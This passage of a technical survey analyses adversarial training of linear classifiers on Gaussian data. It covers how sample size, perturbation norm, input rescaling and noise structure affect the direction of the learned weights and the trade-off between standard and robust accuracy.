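cos θ ≈ 1 / √( 1 + dσ²/(n‖μ‖²) ).

For a given ratio ‖μ‖/σ, only d/n matters. Twice as many features require twice as many inputs for the same angle.

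Suppose that d = 10,000, σ = 5, and every entry of μ is +1 or −1, so ‖μ‖ = 100. The adversary's budget is ε = 50, half the length of μ.

| Training inputs n | Angle θ | Standard error | Robust error at ε = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.7° | 0.004% | over 99.9% |
| 9 | 59.0° | below 0.001% | 39% |
| 16 | 51.3° | below 0.001% | 0.6% |
| 25 | 45.0° | below 0.001% | 0.002% |

A single input is enough to train an excellent standard classifier. Its boundary is only 19.6 from the class mean, but that is almost four standard deviations of the noise. To withstand the attack, the boundary must be well over 50 from the mean, which is possible only with a smaller angle between the classifier's gradient and the line between the class means.

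Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved a result of this kind in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, but for ℓ∞ attacks. In their Gaussian model, ‖μ‖ = √d and σ can be as large as a small multiple of d^(1/4). One labelled input is then enough for a low standard error in any dimension, but the number needed for a low ℓ∞ robust error grows roughly like √d, whatever the learning method. *Robust Alignment* (2026) restates the one-sample theorem and shows that on the order of √d additional unlabelled inputs can close the gap.

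The example shows that the ℓ∞ requirement comes from noise in the learned weights. An ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With one training input, noise raises the average absolute weight to about 4.1, while each feature contributes only 1 on average to the score of the class mean. An adversary can therefore push the class mean across the boundary by changing each feature by 0.25. With the exact weights μ, the adversary would have to change each feature by 1.

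When ‖μ‖ = √d, the sample mean needs about σ²f²/(1 − f²) inputs to keep cos θ above a fixed value f < 1. This number grows like √d if σ grows like d^(1/4), so the larger data requirement applies to ℓ2 as well as ℓ∞, and at the same rate.

### Exact predictions when d/n stays fixed

In classical statistics, n grows while d stays fixed, so estimation error disappears. To study a limit in which the error remains, theorists let n and d grow together, keeping their ratio fixed. Random quantities such as the angle then converge to fixed values that can be calculated.

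Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi did this for adversarial training on two Gaussian classes. Their main tool, the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, replaces an optimisation problem that contains a random n × d matrix with one that contains only random vectors. In the limit, the two problems have the same solution in the respects that matter here. The d unknown weights in the simpler problem then reduce to a few numbers, including the component of w along μ and the length of the rest of w.

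Their results depend on whether the training data are robustly separable, which for ℓ2 means that the largest margin γ exceeds ε. With σ = 1, their equations for this regime amount to finding the largest γ for which some value of cos θ satisfies

1 − cos²θ = (n/d) E[ (γ − ‖μ‖ cos θ + g)₊² ],

where g is a standard normal variable and the subscript + replaces negative values by zero. The right-hand side measures how far inputs would fall short of the margin γ if the weights had only their component along μ to rely on. The left-hand side is the squared length of the perpendicular component, which the learner can use to fit accidents of the training noise and make up the shortfall. A larger n/d leaves less room for such fitting.

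The budget ε doesn't appear in this equation because, as we saw in the previous section, a budget below γ leaves the limiting direction unchanged. Standard accuracy is therefore the same for all such budgets. Robust accuracy still falls as ε grows, because the same classifier faces a stronger attack.

In Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's calculations and experiments, standard accuracy rose with ε once ε exceeded γ, for every value of n/d they tried. The experiments used 400 features and 100 trials per point, and the results from gradient descent matched the predictions almost perfectly.

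The reason lies at the other end of the range. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi note that a sufficiently large budget makes the learned weights zero. As in the previous section, that budget is the length of the sample mean, which in the limit is

√( ‖μ‖² + σ²d/n ).

Between γ and this cut-off, the weights turn from the maximum-margin direction to the direction of the sample mean. The table gives γ and the cut-off for ‖μ‖ = σ = 1, which is close to the experimental setting.

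| n/d | Maximum-margin angle | Its standard error | Budget at which the direction starts to change | Sample-mean angle | Its standard error | Budget at which the weights vanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62° | 32.0% | 1.29 | 55° | 28.2% | 1.73 |
| 1 | 58° | 29.8% | 0.77 | 45° | 24.0% | 1.41 |
| 2 | 55° | 28.2% | 0.33 | 35° | 20.7% | 1.22 |

With a finite sample, the cut-off is always greater than ‖μ‖, its value for unlimited data, because sampling noise makes the classes look further apart than they are. Training can therefore use a budget above ‖μ‖. The resulting classifier isn't robust to perturbations that large, but its direction is better than that of a classifier trained with a smaller budget.

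The sample mean also explains why linear discriminant analysis had better robust accuracy than adversarial training under ℓ2 attacks in Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's comparison, though mostly by a small amount. They use the version that assumes equal noise in all directions, which takes the sample mean as its weights. On data that fit this assumption, no other method, including adversarial training, can do better on average if every direction of μ is equally likely beforehand. This is because, given the sample, how plausible a direction is depends only on its angle to the sample mean, and falls as that angle grows.

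The best training budget generally differs from the attacker's budget at test time and depends on the norm and on n/d, as Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi point out. For ℓ2 and equal noise, the best training budget doesn't depend on the test budget, because by the accuracy formula the smallest angle is always best. At n/d = 2 and a test budget of 0.5, the maximum-margin classifier has a robust error of 46.9%, while the sample-mean direction has a robust error of 37.6%. Adversarial training reaches the sample-mean direction only as its budget approaches 1.22, so training with ε = 0.5 gives a classifier between the two.

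Their extension to unequal noise requires μ to be an eigenvector of Σ, which is exactly the case in which the ideal direction doesn't depend on the budget. All the turning in their results is therefore a reduction in estimation error, not the turn from Σ⁻¹μ towards μ derived in earlier sections.

### When fitting every label does little harm

A classifier that fits all its training labels, including wrong ones, can still have a low error on new data. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2023) proves this for adversarially trained linear classifiers on two classes with sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Under moderate ℓp perturbations, the errors on unperturbed and adversarially perturbed data can both come close to their lowest possible values.

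A linear classifier can fit reversed training labels and still have low error on new inputs. In an example with a million features, 100 training inputs, σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 20, 10 of the labels are reversed. The training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the maximum-margin direction is close to the average of the inputs multiplied by their given labels. A classifier with this average as its weight vector assigns all 100 inputs their given labels, including the 10 reversed ones, and each input is at a distance of more than 90 from the boundary. The angle between the average and μ is 81°, so the class mean is 3.2 from the boundary. This gives a standard error of 0.08% and a robust error of about 1.5% at ε = 1.

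At ε = 5, the robust error is 97%, although perfect alignment would make it negligible. Adversarial training with ε = 5 doesn't help, because every training input is already more than 90 from the boundary, nearly thirty times as far as a typical new input. Overfitting is harmless in this example only for perturbations well below ‖μ‖ cos θ, and we can't infer that limit from a large training margin.

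### Which overlaps determine the errors?

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) also keeps n/d fixed, but allows variances to differ and generates labels differently. Inputs come from a single Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σₓ. Each label is the sign of t·x plus noise, where t is a fixed vector called the teacher. The measure of a perturbation's length can weight directions differently, and training can assume a different measure from the attacker's.

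Their proof runs through an approximate message passing algorithm, an iterative procedure whose average behaviour in high dimensions follows a few deterministic equations. Tanner and colleagues construct a version whose end point minimises the adversarial training loss. Eight coupled equations for eight numbers then replace the search for d weights. Apart from a factor of 1/d, the quantities with a direct geometric meaning are:

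- m = tᵀΣₓw, the overlap between the learned weights and the teacher;
- q = wᵀΣₓw, the variance of the learned scores;
- P, the squared length of w as the training adversary measures it;
- A, the squared length of w as the actual attacker measures it.

For an ordinary ℓ2 adversary, P and A are both ‖w‖². With ρ = tᵀΣₓt for the variance of the teacher's noiseless scores, and τ² for the variance of the label noise, the standard error is

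(1/π) arccos( m / √((ρ + τ²)q) ).

The ratio m/√(ρq) is the correlation between the learned scores and the teacher's, and at a given noise level standard error depends only on this ratio. Robust error also depends on √(A/q), which converts the length of an attack into standard deviations of the score. P affects these errors only through training, where it sets the size of the penalty and so influences the other overlaps.

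If all features have the same variance and the adversary treats them equally, the training budget makes little difference in large samples. Tanner and colleagues prove that the budget then changes either error by at most a constant times d/n. If two or more groups of features differ in variance, the effect can persist however large n/d becomes.

The overlap m describes alignment with the teacher, which generally isn't the class-separating vector. In this model the average of yx points along Σₓt, because features with a larger variance differ more between the classes. The Stein calculation in the previous section carries over, and for unlimited data and an ℓ2 adversary it gives

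w ∝ (Σₓ + λI)⁻¹Σₓt,

for a smooth convex loss with noisy labels and no weight decay, as long as the weights don't vanish. The ridge term λ is zero without an adversary and positive with one, though here its size depends on the loss. Standard training therefore recovers the direction of the teacher. By the lemma on variances, adversarial training never makes the angle to the class means larger than standard training does, and it makes it smaller unless t lies in a single eigenspace of Σₓ. In that case the direction doesn't change at all.

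With Σₓ = diag(1, 0.01) and t = (2, 20), for instance, the class means differ along (2, 0.2). The directions of t and this difference are the same as in the running example, so standard training leaves an angle of 78.6° between them. Adversarial training reduces the angle by turning the weights away from the teacher. Tanner and colleagues observed the corresponding effect on errors when the variances followed a power law, as they roughly do in natural images. With many samples, adversarial training raised standard error and reduced the share of inputs that were classified correctly but that an attack could flip. The total robust error didn't always fall.

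Tanner and colleagues also found that weight decay, which matches adversarial training exactly for unlimited Gaussian data, does not fully match it for finite samples. For finite n/d and equal variances, the standard error still depended on the training budget even when they chose the weight decay that minimized that error at each sample size. For small budgets, they approximate adversarial training by a standard loss with a penalty proportional to the squared length of w, which weight decay supplies, and another proportional to the length itself, which weight decay lacks.

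The difference between teacher and learner also affects what counts as a successful attack. A *consistent* attack changes the classifier's answer but not the teacher's label. If the learned weights matched the teacher's exactly, the two boundaries would coincide and no such attack would exist. As n and d grow with n/d fixed, estimation error keeps the boundaries from coinciding, and *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) describes how consistent attacks proliferate. The paper scales the attack budget with the dimension, because a perturbation that is too small has no effect in the limit and one that is too large can flip any label.

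### Learning from a stream

The results so far describe the classifier at the end of training, while *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) describes how it changes during training. Each gradient step uses one new input, and the number of steps grows in proportion to d. The inputs come from two Gaussian classes whose covariances may differ but share the same eigenvectors. As d grows, the random course of training approaches the solution of a system of differential equations, for both logistic regression and least squares. The equations track ‖w‖ and, for each class mean μ, w·μ, so they also determine the alignment angle throughout training.

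Sabelli obtains an explicit end point for a simpler problem, least-squares regression on inputs from a single Gaussian. When training converges, it reaches a ridge solution whose ridge term is the regularisation that the adversary effectively adds at the end. This term depends on the learning rate, so two runs with the same budget but different learning rates can end in different directions, an effect absent from the closed-form theory. Sabelli also proves that no constant learning rate guarantees that every step brings the weights closer to the adversarial optimum, even when the targets contain no noise, whereas standard least squares without noise does have such a rate.

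### A case where adversarial training raises robust error

With few training inputs, adversarial training can also make a linear classifier less robust to the attack it trains against. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) proved this in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*. Their attack changes only the feature that carries the class, rather than all features as an ℓ2 attack can, so it directly removes information about the label. They observed the same effect in image classifiers under attacks such as masks that cover part of the picture.

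A version of their linear model with convenient numbers shows the mechanism. The first feature is exactly 4 in class +1 and −4 in class −1. The other 999 features are pure noise with variance 1, and there are 100 training inputs. In such a small sample the noise features alone can separate the classes, with a margin of about 3. Weights at angle θ to μ can then achieve a margin of

4 cos θ + 3 sin θ,

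which is largest when tan θ = 3/4, at an angle of 36.9°. An adversary who can reduce the first feature by 2 changes the 4 in this expression to 2. Adversarial training therefore ends at tan θ = 3/2, an angle of 56.3°. Because the attack weakens the only useful feature in training, the learner relies more on accidental patterns in the others.

The robust error against this attack, Φ(−2/tan θ), is 0.4% after standard training and 9.1% after adversarial training. Adversarial training also raises the standard error, from almost zero to 0.4%. The problem disappears once there are more than about two training inputs per noise feature. The noise can then no longer separate the classes, and both kinds of training put all the weight on the first feature.

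An ℓ2 budget of 2 would have left the direction unchanged, since the maximum margin is 5. As ε rises from 5 to the cut-off at about 5.1, the weights turn towards the sample mean, which is at 38.3° to μ, slightly further away than the maximum-margin direction. The sample mean is the best estimate when noise is equal in all directions, but here the first feature has no noise. So even for ℓ2 attacks, a larger budget can increase the angle when the classifier learns from a finite sample, although it never does for the ideal classifier.

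## Does the effect depend on measuring perturbations in ℓ2?

In the last example the adversary could change only one feature, and training against it turned the weights away from that feature. The set of allowed perturbations also matters with unlimited data. The best robust weights turn towards μ under ℓ2, but under another norm they turn towards a different direction, and their angle to μ can grow.

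### Budgets that differ between directions

Suppose the adversary may use any perturbation δ with

δᵀQ⁻¹δ ≤ ε²,

where Q is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. If Q is diagonal with entries qₖ, an adversary who changes only feature k can move it by ε√qₖ. The allowed perturbations fill an ellipsoid, which is a ball when Q = I.

Bhagoji and colleagues' result covers such budgets, so the best robust weights are still Σ⁻¹(μ − z), with z now the most damaging shift inside the ellipsoid. The worst attack on these weights, which z must match as before, points along Qw instead of w, so z = λQw for some positive λ. Substituting this into Σw = μ − z gives

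w = (Σ + λQ)⁻¹μ, with ε = λ√(wᵀQw).

As ε approaches √(μᵀQ⁻¹μ), the budget at which the adversary can merge the classes, λ grows without limit and w turns towards Q⁻¹μ. When Q = I, the weights take the ridge form and turn towards μ. When Q = Σ, the mismatch that Ilyas and colleagues describe is absent, and the weights are Σ⁻¹μ/(1 + λ). Their direction stays the same as ε grows, but the robust error, Φ(ε − √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)), still rises.

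Other choices of Q can increase the angle between the weights and μ. In the running example, Σ = diag(1, 0.01) and μ = (2, 0.2). If Q = diag(1, 0.0001), the adversary can move the first feature a hundred times as far as the second, but the first feature's noise is only ten times as large. The adversary can therefore move the second feature less relative to its noise, so the weights turn towards (2, 2000) and the angle rises from 78.6° to 84.2°.

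### Rescaling the inputs

Rescaling the inputs before training changes Q, often unintentionally. If a diagonal matrix D multiplies the features, an ℓ2 budget of ε on the rescaled inputs means ‖Dδ‖ ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation in the original units. This corresponds to Q = D⁻².

A suitable linear transformation of the inputs doesn't affect the standard classifier, because its weights adjust to give every input the same score as before. *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (2018) uses the underlying fact that such a transformation preserves the Mahalanobis distances between classes. These distances are measured in standard deviations and determine the standard classifier's error rate. The robust classifier's scores can change under the same transformation.

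In the running example, multiplying the second feature by 10 gives Q = Σ, and ℓ2 adversarial training no longer turns the weights at any budget. Multiplying it by 100 instead gives the matrix diag(1, 0.0001) from above. In these rescaled units, the standard weights are (2, 0.2), the class means differ along (2, 20), and a growing budget reduces the angle between the weights and the mean difference from 78.6° towards zero. For the same classifiers in the original units, the angle rises to 84.2°. Whether adversarial training "aligns" the gradient can therefore depend on the units used to measure the angle.

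Whitening, which Tanay and Griffin applied to their digits, always removes the turn in the Gaussian model. It does so whether it uses the covariance within each class or that of the whole data set, Σ + μμᵀ, because Σ⁻¹μ solves the equation for w in both cases, up to length. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation within a class has the same effect if the features are uncorrelated, but dividing every pixel by the same number only changes the units of ε.

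Someone who wants to rescale the inputs but still defend against attacks measured in the original units can allow perturbations δ′ of the rescaled input with δ′ᵀD⁻²δ′ ≤ ε². Training then gives the same classifier as without rescaling.

Early stopping doesn't adapt to the adversary in this way. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) gives an example with two features of equal variance and true weights (1/√m, 1). With a budget of r, the adversary can move the first feature by r√m but the second by only r/√m. Setting the first weight to zero would remove almost all the damage an attack can do and add only 1/m to the squared error. But gradient descent from zero on unlimited data moves straight towards the true weights, so stopping early changes the length of w but not its direction. As m grows, the ratio of the robust error at the best stopping point to the lowest possible robust error grows without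 limit. The paper proposes a modified gradient descent for such attacks.

### When every feature can change by ε

Under an ℓ∞ budget, which limits the change to each feature, the worst attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, write the optimal robust weights as

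w = Σ⁻¹(μ − εz\*),

where z\* is the vector that minimises

(μ − εz)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − εz)

among all z with entries between −1 and 1. The product εz\* corresponds to the shift z in the ℓ2 formula, and again unequal classes change only the intercept.

If Σ = σ²I, the adversary can minimise the expression one feature at a time, by moving each mean as close to zero as the budget allows. The weights are then proportional to

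sign(μₖ) max(|μₖ| − ε, 0).

This operation, soft-thresholding, shrinks every entry of μ towards zero by ε and sets entries smaller than ε in magnitude to zero. Dobriban and colleagues prove that these weights are the best a linear classifier can have, whether or not the classes are balanced. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues' formula implies that no classifier with a curved boundary does better.

For μ = (2, 0.5), the weights point along μ if there is no adversary or if perturbations are measured in ℓ2. With ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε = 0.5, the weights become (1.5, 0), which is 14.0° away from μ. The angle stays the same until ε = 2, where robust classification becomes impossible. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the turned weights have a robust error of 6.7%, compared with 7.3% for weights along μ.

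When the noise is equal in every coordinate, ℓ∞ training never turns the gradient towards μ as ε grows, which can be shown by differentiating cos θ with respect to ε and applying Cauchy–Schwarz. The angle θ stays at zero only if all non-zero entries of μ have the same magnitude. Dobriban and colleagues treat the simplest such case, in which μ has a single non-zero entry and the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ solutions coincide.

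The turn can also be large and abrupt. Suppose that one feature has mean 1.1, 99 others have mean 1, and σ = 0.05. At ε = 0.9 the angle between the weights and μ is 5°, but at ε = 1 only the first feature has nonzero weight and the angle is 83.7°. The robust error at ε = 1 is 2.3%, compared with 41% for weights along μ, but the Euclidean distance from the class mean to the boundary falls from 10.0 to 1.1. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) proves that a conflict between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 robustness can be unavoidable. It gives a problem in d dimensions where improving ℓ∞ robustness reduces ℓ2 robustness by an amount of order at least 1 − 1/√d.

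Comparing ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations at the same ε can mislead, because in d dimensions an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows perturbations of Euclidean length up to ε√d. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) applies both kinds to data with two features and rescales them to equalise their overall magnitude.

### Unequal noise and estimated means

When the features have different variances but no correlation, the adversary's best shift is the same as before, and the classifier's weights are the thresholded means divided by the variances. In the running example, increasing the ℓ∞ budget ε turns the weights towards μ and then past it. The weights are (1.9, 10) at ε = 0.1, which is 73.5° from μ, and (1.81, 1) at ε = 0.19, which is 23.2° from μ. They align with μ at about ε = 0.198. From ε = 0.2 onwards, the second weight is zero and the angle is 5.7°.

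ℓ∞ adversarial training can also leave a large angle between the weights and μ unchanged. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that, for equal classes, the standard and robust directions coincide if and only if there is a constant c ≥ ε such that every entry of μ has size at most c, and those where Σ⁻¹μ is non-zero have size exactly c and the same sign as the corresponding entry of Σ⁻¹μ. For example, with μ = (1, 1) and Σ = diag(1, 0.01), the weights point along (1, 100), at 44.4° to μ, for every ℓ∞ budget below 1. An ℓ2 adversary would turn them towards μ. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues don't expect real data to have the symmetry that their condition requires.

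With a finite sample, thresholding can bring the weights closer to the true μ even when the noise is equal. Dobriban and colleagues show that for a linear loss and weights of length at most 1, ℓ∞ adversarial training soft-thresholds the sample mean. Suppose 100 of 10,000 features have mean 1, the rest have mean 0, σ = 1, and there are 25 training inputs. The sample mean is about 63° from μ, because each of the 9,900 features with mean 0 adds a little noise. A budget of 0.5 removes most of these contributions and reduces the angle to about 24°. Thresholding helps here because most entries of μ are zero.

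### What stays true for every norm

Let ‖w‖\* be the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the score. This is the dual norm of w. It equals ‖w‖ for an ℓ2 adversary, √(wᵀQw) for the ellipsoid and ‖w‖₁ for ℓ∞. The earlier formula for robust error then becomes

Φ( −(w·μ − ε‖w‖\*) / √(wᵀΣw) ).

Dobriban and colleagues prove that, for equal noise and classifiers without an intercept, the weights with the lowest robust error also minimise every strictly decreasing loss among weights of the same length. This holds for any perturbation norm. In the same theorem, they also claim that the best intercept is zero for any convex loss, but this is false when the classes are unequal in size. Even without an adversary, logistic regression then needs an intercept of ln(π/(1 − π)), where π is the share of class +1.

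Measured in the adversary's norm, the distance from the class mean to the boundary is

r = w·μ / ‖w‖\*.

For the best robust classifier, r never falls as the budget grows, whatever the norm and the covariance. The proof, which is not from any of these papers, compares two budgets ε₁ < ε₂ at which the classes are still separable better than by chance. Scale both optimal weight vectors so that their scores have a standard deviation of 1, and let b₁ and b₂ be their dual norms. Each vector is at least as good as the other at its own budget:

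b₁(r₁ − ε₁) ≥ b₂(r₂ − ε₁) and b₂(r₂ − ε₂) ≥ b₁(r₁ − ε₂).

Adding the two inequalities gives b₂ ≤ b₁. If r₂ were smaller than r₁, the second inequality would require b₂ > b₁, since r₂ exceeds ε₂. So r₂ is at least r₁.

For ℓ2, r equals ‖μ‖ cos θ, which gives the earlier result that the angle can only fall. For other norms, r can rise while cos θ falls. In the example with μ = (2, 0.5), the turn to (1, 0) raises the ℓ∞ distance from 1.7 to 2.

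Geometrically, if we enlarge the set of allowed perturbations until its surface passes through μ, the limiting direction of the robust weights is perpendicular to the surface at μ, provided the surface is smooth there. A sphere gives μ, an ellipsoid gives Q⁻¹μ, and a cube gives the axis along which μ has its largest entry. The table applies this to the running example, whose standard weights are at 78.6° to μ.

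| Adversary | Direction that the weights approach | Angle to μ in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (Q = I) | (2, 0.2) | 0° |
| Matched to the noise (Q = Σ) | (2, 20) | 78.6° |
| Q = diag(1, 0.0001) | (2, 2000) | 84.2° |
| ℓ∞ | (1, 0) | 5.7° |

These differences shrink at small budgets. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, allow classifiers with boundaries of any shape and adversaries with any norm. They prove that, under mild conditions on the data, the robust boundary lies within a constant times √ε of the most accurate one inside a bounded region. If the most accurate boundary is smooth in a sense suited to the norm, the distance is at most a constant times ε. A flat boundary meets this condition for every norm, so the stronger bound applies to the Gaussian model. However, the constant depends on the data,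 and in the running example an ℓ2 budget of only 0.26 turned the weights by 39°.

### Choosing a norm

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) argues that the norm should match the threat, and notes that researchers have chosen perturbation sizes arbitrarily for each data set. It proposes setting ε so that attacks reduce accuracy by a chosen fraction, but this rule does not determine which norm to use.

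Tanner and colleagues compared differently shaped training budgets. In their model with two groups of features, one more robust than the other, giving the less robust group more protection reduced the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack could flip, but raised the standard error. On CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images, they found it effective to protect all directions equally or to protect each direction in inverse proportion to its variance. The second choice is the opposite of Q = Σ, and turns the weights away from low-variance directions even more strongly than ℓ2 does.

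The perturbation norm also affects which regularisation works best. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) studied linear classifiers with equal feature variances and a fixed ratio of training inputs to features. Penalising the weights in the norm dual to the perturbation norm could give significantly better accuracy and robustness than other penalties. For ℓ∞ attacks, this means penalising the sum of the absolute weights instead of using weight decay. When data were scarce, the choice of penalty mattered more as perturbations grew.

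Other recent work adapts the perturbations to the network during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) chooses the exponent p of an ℓp norm according to how few components dominate the gradient, in order to prevent catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness in fast adversarial training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) looks for the best distribution of training perturbations. In its experiments, this distribution resembled a Gaussian stretched along the principal components of the data. In the linear model, adding Gaussian noise with covariance λQ to the inputs gives the weights (Σ + λQ)⁻¹μ, so the noise would not turn the gradient if Q were proportional to Σ.

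## What does the classifier give up by turning towards the class means?

In the Gaussian model, a robust classifier that turns away from Σ⁻¹μ makes more errors on unperturbed inputs, whatever norm the adversary uses. For an ℓ2 adversary, the loss in accuracy ranges from zero to almost the entire advantage over guessing, depending on Σ and μ. The robust classifier can also lose accuracy on data unlike its training data, because it gives more weight to features with large mean differences, even if those features predict the label only in the training data.

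### The price in the Gaussian model

The standard error Φ(−w·μ/√(wᵀΣw)) is lowest only in the direction Σ⁻¹μ, so turning away from that direction raises it. It also never falls as the budget ε grows. If we scale the scores to a standard deviation of 1, a larger ε shortens the best weights, as the previous section's proof showed, but it also reduces w·μ, which raises the standard error.

Adversarial training does not raise standard error if μ lies in a single eigenspace of Σ, because the classifier's direction then never changes. Otherwise, for very small ε, replacing the standard weights with the robust ones raises standard error by about as much as it lowers robust error, and both changes grow with the square of ε. As ε increases further, the reduction in robust error becomes larger relative to the increase in standard error. In the running example at ε = 0.26, the robust weights raise standard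 error by about 1.2 percentage points and lower robust error by 12 points.

As ε approaches ‖μ‖, the weights approach μ and the standard error approaches

Φ( −‖μ‖² / √(μᵀΣμ) ).

The standard classifier's class means lie √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) standard deviations from the boundary. By Kantorovich's inequality, at least a fraction 2√κ/(1 + κ) of that distance remains after the full turn. The same expression bounds the angle of the turn, but the angle and the accuracy loss are largest for different μ. The running example has the largest angle its κ allows, yet the full turn raises the standard error only from 0.23% to 2.2%. The accuracy loss is largest when μ has equal components along the axes of largest and smallest variance. If Σ stays the same but μ is changed to (0.28, 0.28), the standard error also starts at 0.23%, but a full turn of only 44.4° raises it to about 29%.

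Image networks show a similar trade-off. Ilyas and colleagues report that ℓ2 adversarial training with ε = 0.5 lowered standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.3% to 90.8% and raised accuracy under attack at the same ε from 0% to 70.9%.

With few training inputs, adversarial training can instead raise standard accuracy, because it can reduce estimation error. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained networks against ℓ2 attacks on training sets of different sizes. Adversarial training improved standard accuracy when the sets were small, most clearly for MNIST. As the sets grew, the improvement shrank, and eventually adversarial training reduced standard accuracy.

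### One strong feature and many weak ones

To explain this loss, Tsipras and colleagues built a classification task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, even with unlimited data. The first feature equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95 and η = 4/√d, the first feature alone gives 95% accuracy. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all d has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so its mean is four standard deviations from zero. A classifier that averages the weak features is right on more than 99.99% of inputs.

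The adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of at least 2η, which is 0.08 for d = 10,000. That is enough to move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so that together they look exactly like weak features of the opposite class. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has a robust accuracy of at most

pδ / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ, where δ is the classifier's standard error rate. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%.

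The bound follows from comparing attacked inputs with ordinary ones. Suppose an input of class +1 has the usual first feature, +1, and the adversary reverses its weak features. The result is indistinguishable from an unperturbed input of class −1 whose first feature is wrong. A highly accurate classifier must assign most such inputs to class −1, so it gets most of the attacked inputs wrong. Unperturbed inputs with a wrong first feature make up a share 1 − p of the data, so a classifier with total error δ can err on at most a fraction δ/(1 − p) of them. The attacked inputs that look like them make up a share p, and multiplying p by δ/(1 − p) gives the bound. (Attacked inputs whose own first feature is wrong can't raise it when p is at least one half.) The argument doesn't depend on the form of the classifier, so the bound covers neural networks as well as linear classifiers.

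Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a support vector machine on this task with η at least 4/√d and p at most 0.975, standard training gives over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the first feature, which gives accuracy p on both measures for any ε below 1.

This result doesn't carry over to ℓ2, where the first feature is easier to attack than the weak ones. Moving every weak feature by 2η takes a step of Euclidean length 8, whereas a step of length 1 erases the first feature. An ℓ2 adversary with a budget of 1 raises the averaging classifier's error to only about 0.13%. The class means differ along (0.9, η, …, η), which is 12.7° from the averaging classifier's weights and 77.3° from the first feature's axis. In this model, training against an ℓ∞ adversary therefore turns the gradient away from the line between the class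 means. The model shows that gaining robustness can reduce accuracy, but it isn't an example of the turn that ℓ2 training produces.

Tsipras and colleagues found the same pattern in linear classifiers on MNIST. The standard classifier gave some weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold, much as soft-thresholding would. Standard training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding the remaining pixels raised standard accuracy and lowered robustness.

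### When accuracy and robustness are compatible

Gaussian classes overlap, so every classifier makes some errors on them. If the classes are instead far enough apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ilyas and colleagues give an example with two predictive features, where many boundaries make no errors but the robust one ignores the second feature. They write that any standard loss leads to an accurate but non-robust boundary, and that only robust training finds the robust one.

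This claim needs a qualification for linear classifiers and ℓ2 attacks. If some linear boundary stays further than ε from every input, so does the maximum-margin boundary, which standard logistic regression eventually finds. But finding it can take so long that the claim holds in practice. Suppose the first feature always equals y, and the second is 10y for 95% of inputs and −10y for the rest. A boundary that ignores the second feature withstands every ℓ2 attack smaller than 1. In standard training, the second weight settles near 0.15, while the first grows only logarithmically. The classifier stops making errors once the first weight exceeds 1.5, but the unusual 5% of inputs stay vulnerable at ε = 0.9 until that weight reaches about 14.7. With gradient steps of size 1, that takes several million steps.

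In this example, making the classifier robust doesn't lower its accuracy, but it also doesn't align the weights with the difference between the class means. That difference lies along (1, 9), which is 83.7° from the robust weights.

Real image classes may be separated in this sense. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2022) cites a 2020 finding by Yang and colleagues that, in a few collections, images of different classes lie further apart than the perturbations researchers usually allow. If so, a classifier can in principle be both robust and accurate, though it may not be linear or easy to learn.

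### Directions that cost nothing to defend

Some attacks don't harm accuracy because they act on directions that the classifier doesn't need. Tanner and colleagues compared two kinds of attack in their teacher model, each time training against the same shape of perturbation that the attacker used. When the attack was strongest in directions orthogonal to the teacher vector, a large enough training budget reduced robust error to the level of standard error. When the attack was strongest along the teacher vector, robust error was lowest at one particular training budget, which had to be found by cross-validation.

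The formula for ellipsoidal budgets gives the matching condition for two Gaussian classes. The robust weights are (Σ + λQ)⁻¹μ, and they equal the standard weights Σ⁻¹μ for every λ if

QΣ⁻¹μ = 0.

Here Q may have zero eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the adversary can't perturb the input. The condition means that no allowed perturbation changes the standard classifier's score. Such an attack has no effect with unlimited data, but with a finite sample, noise gives the learned weights a component in the attacked directions. Adversarial training can remove that component without affecting anything useful.

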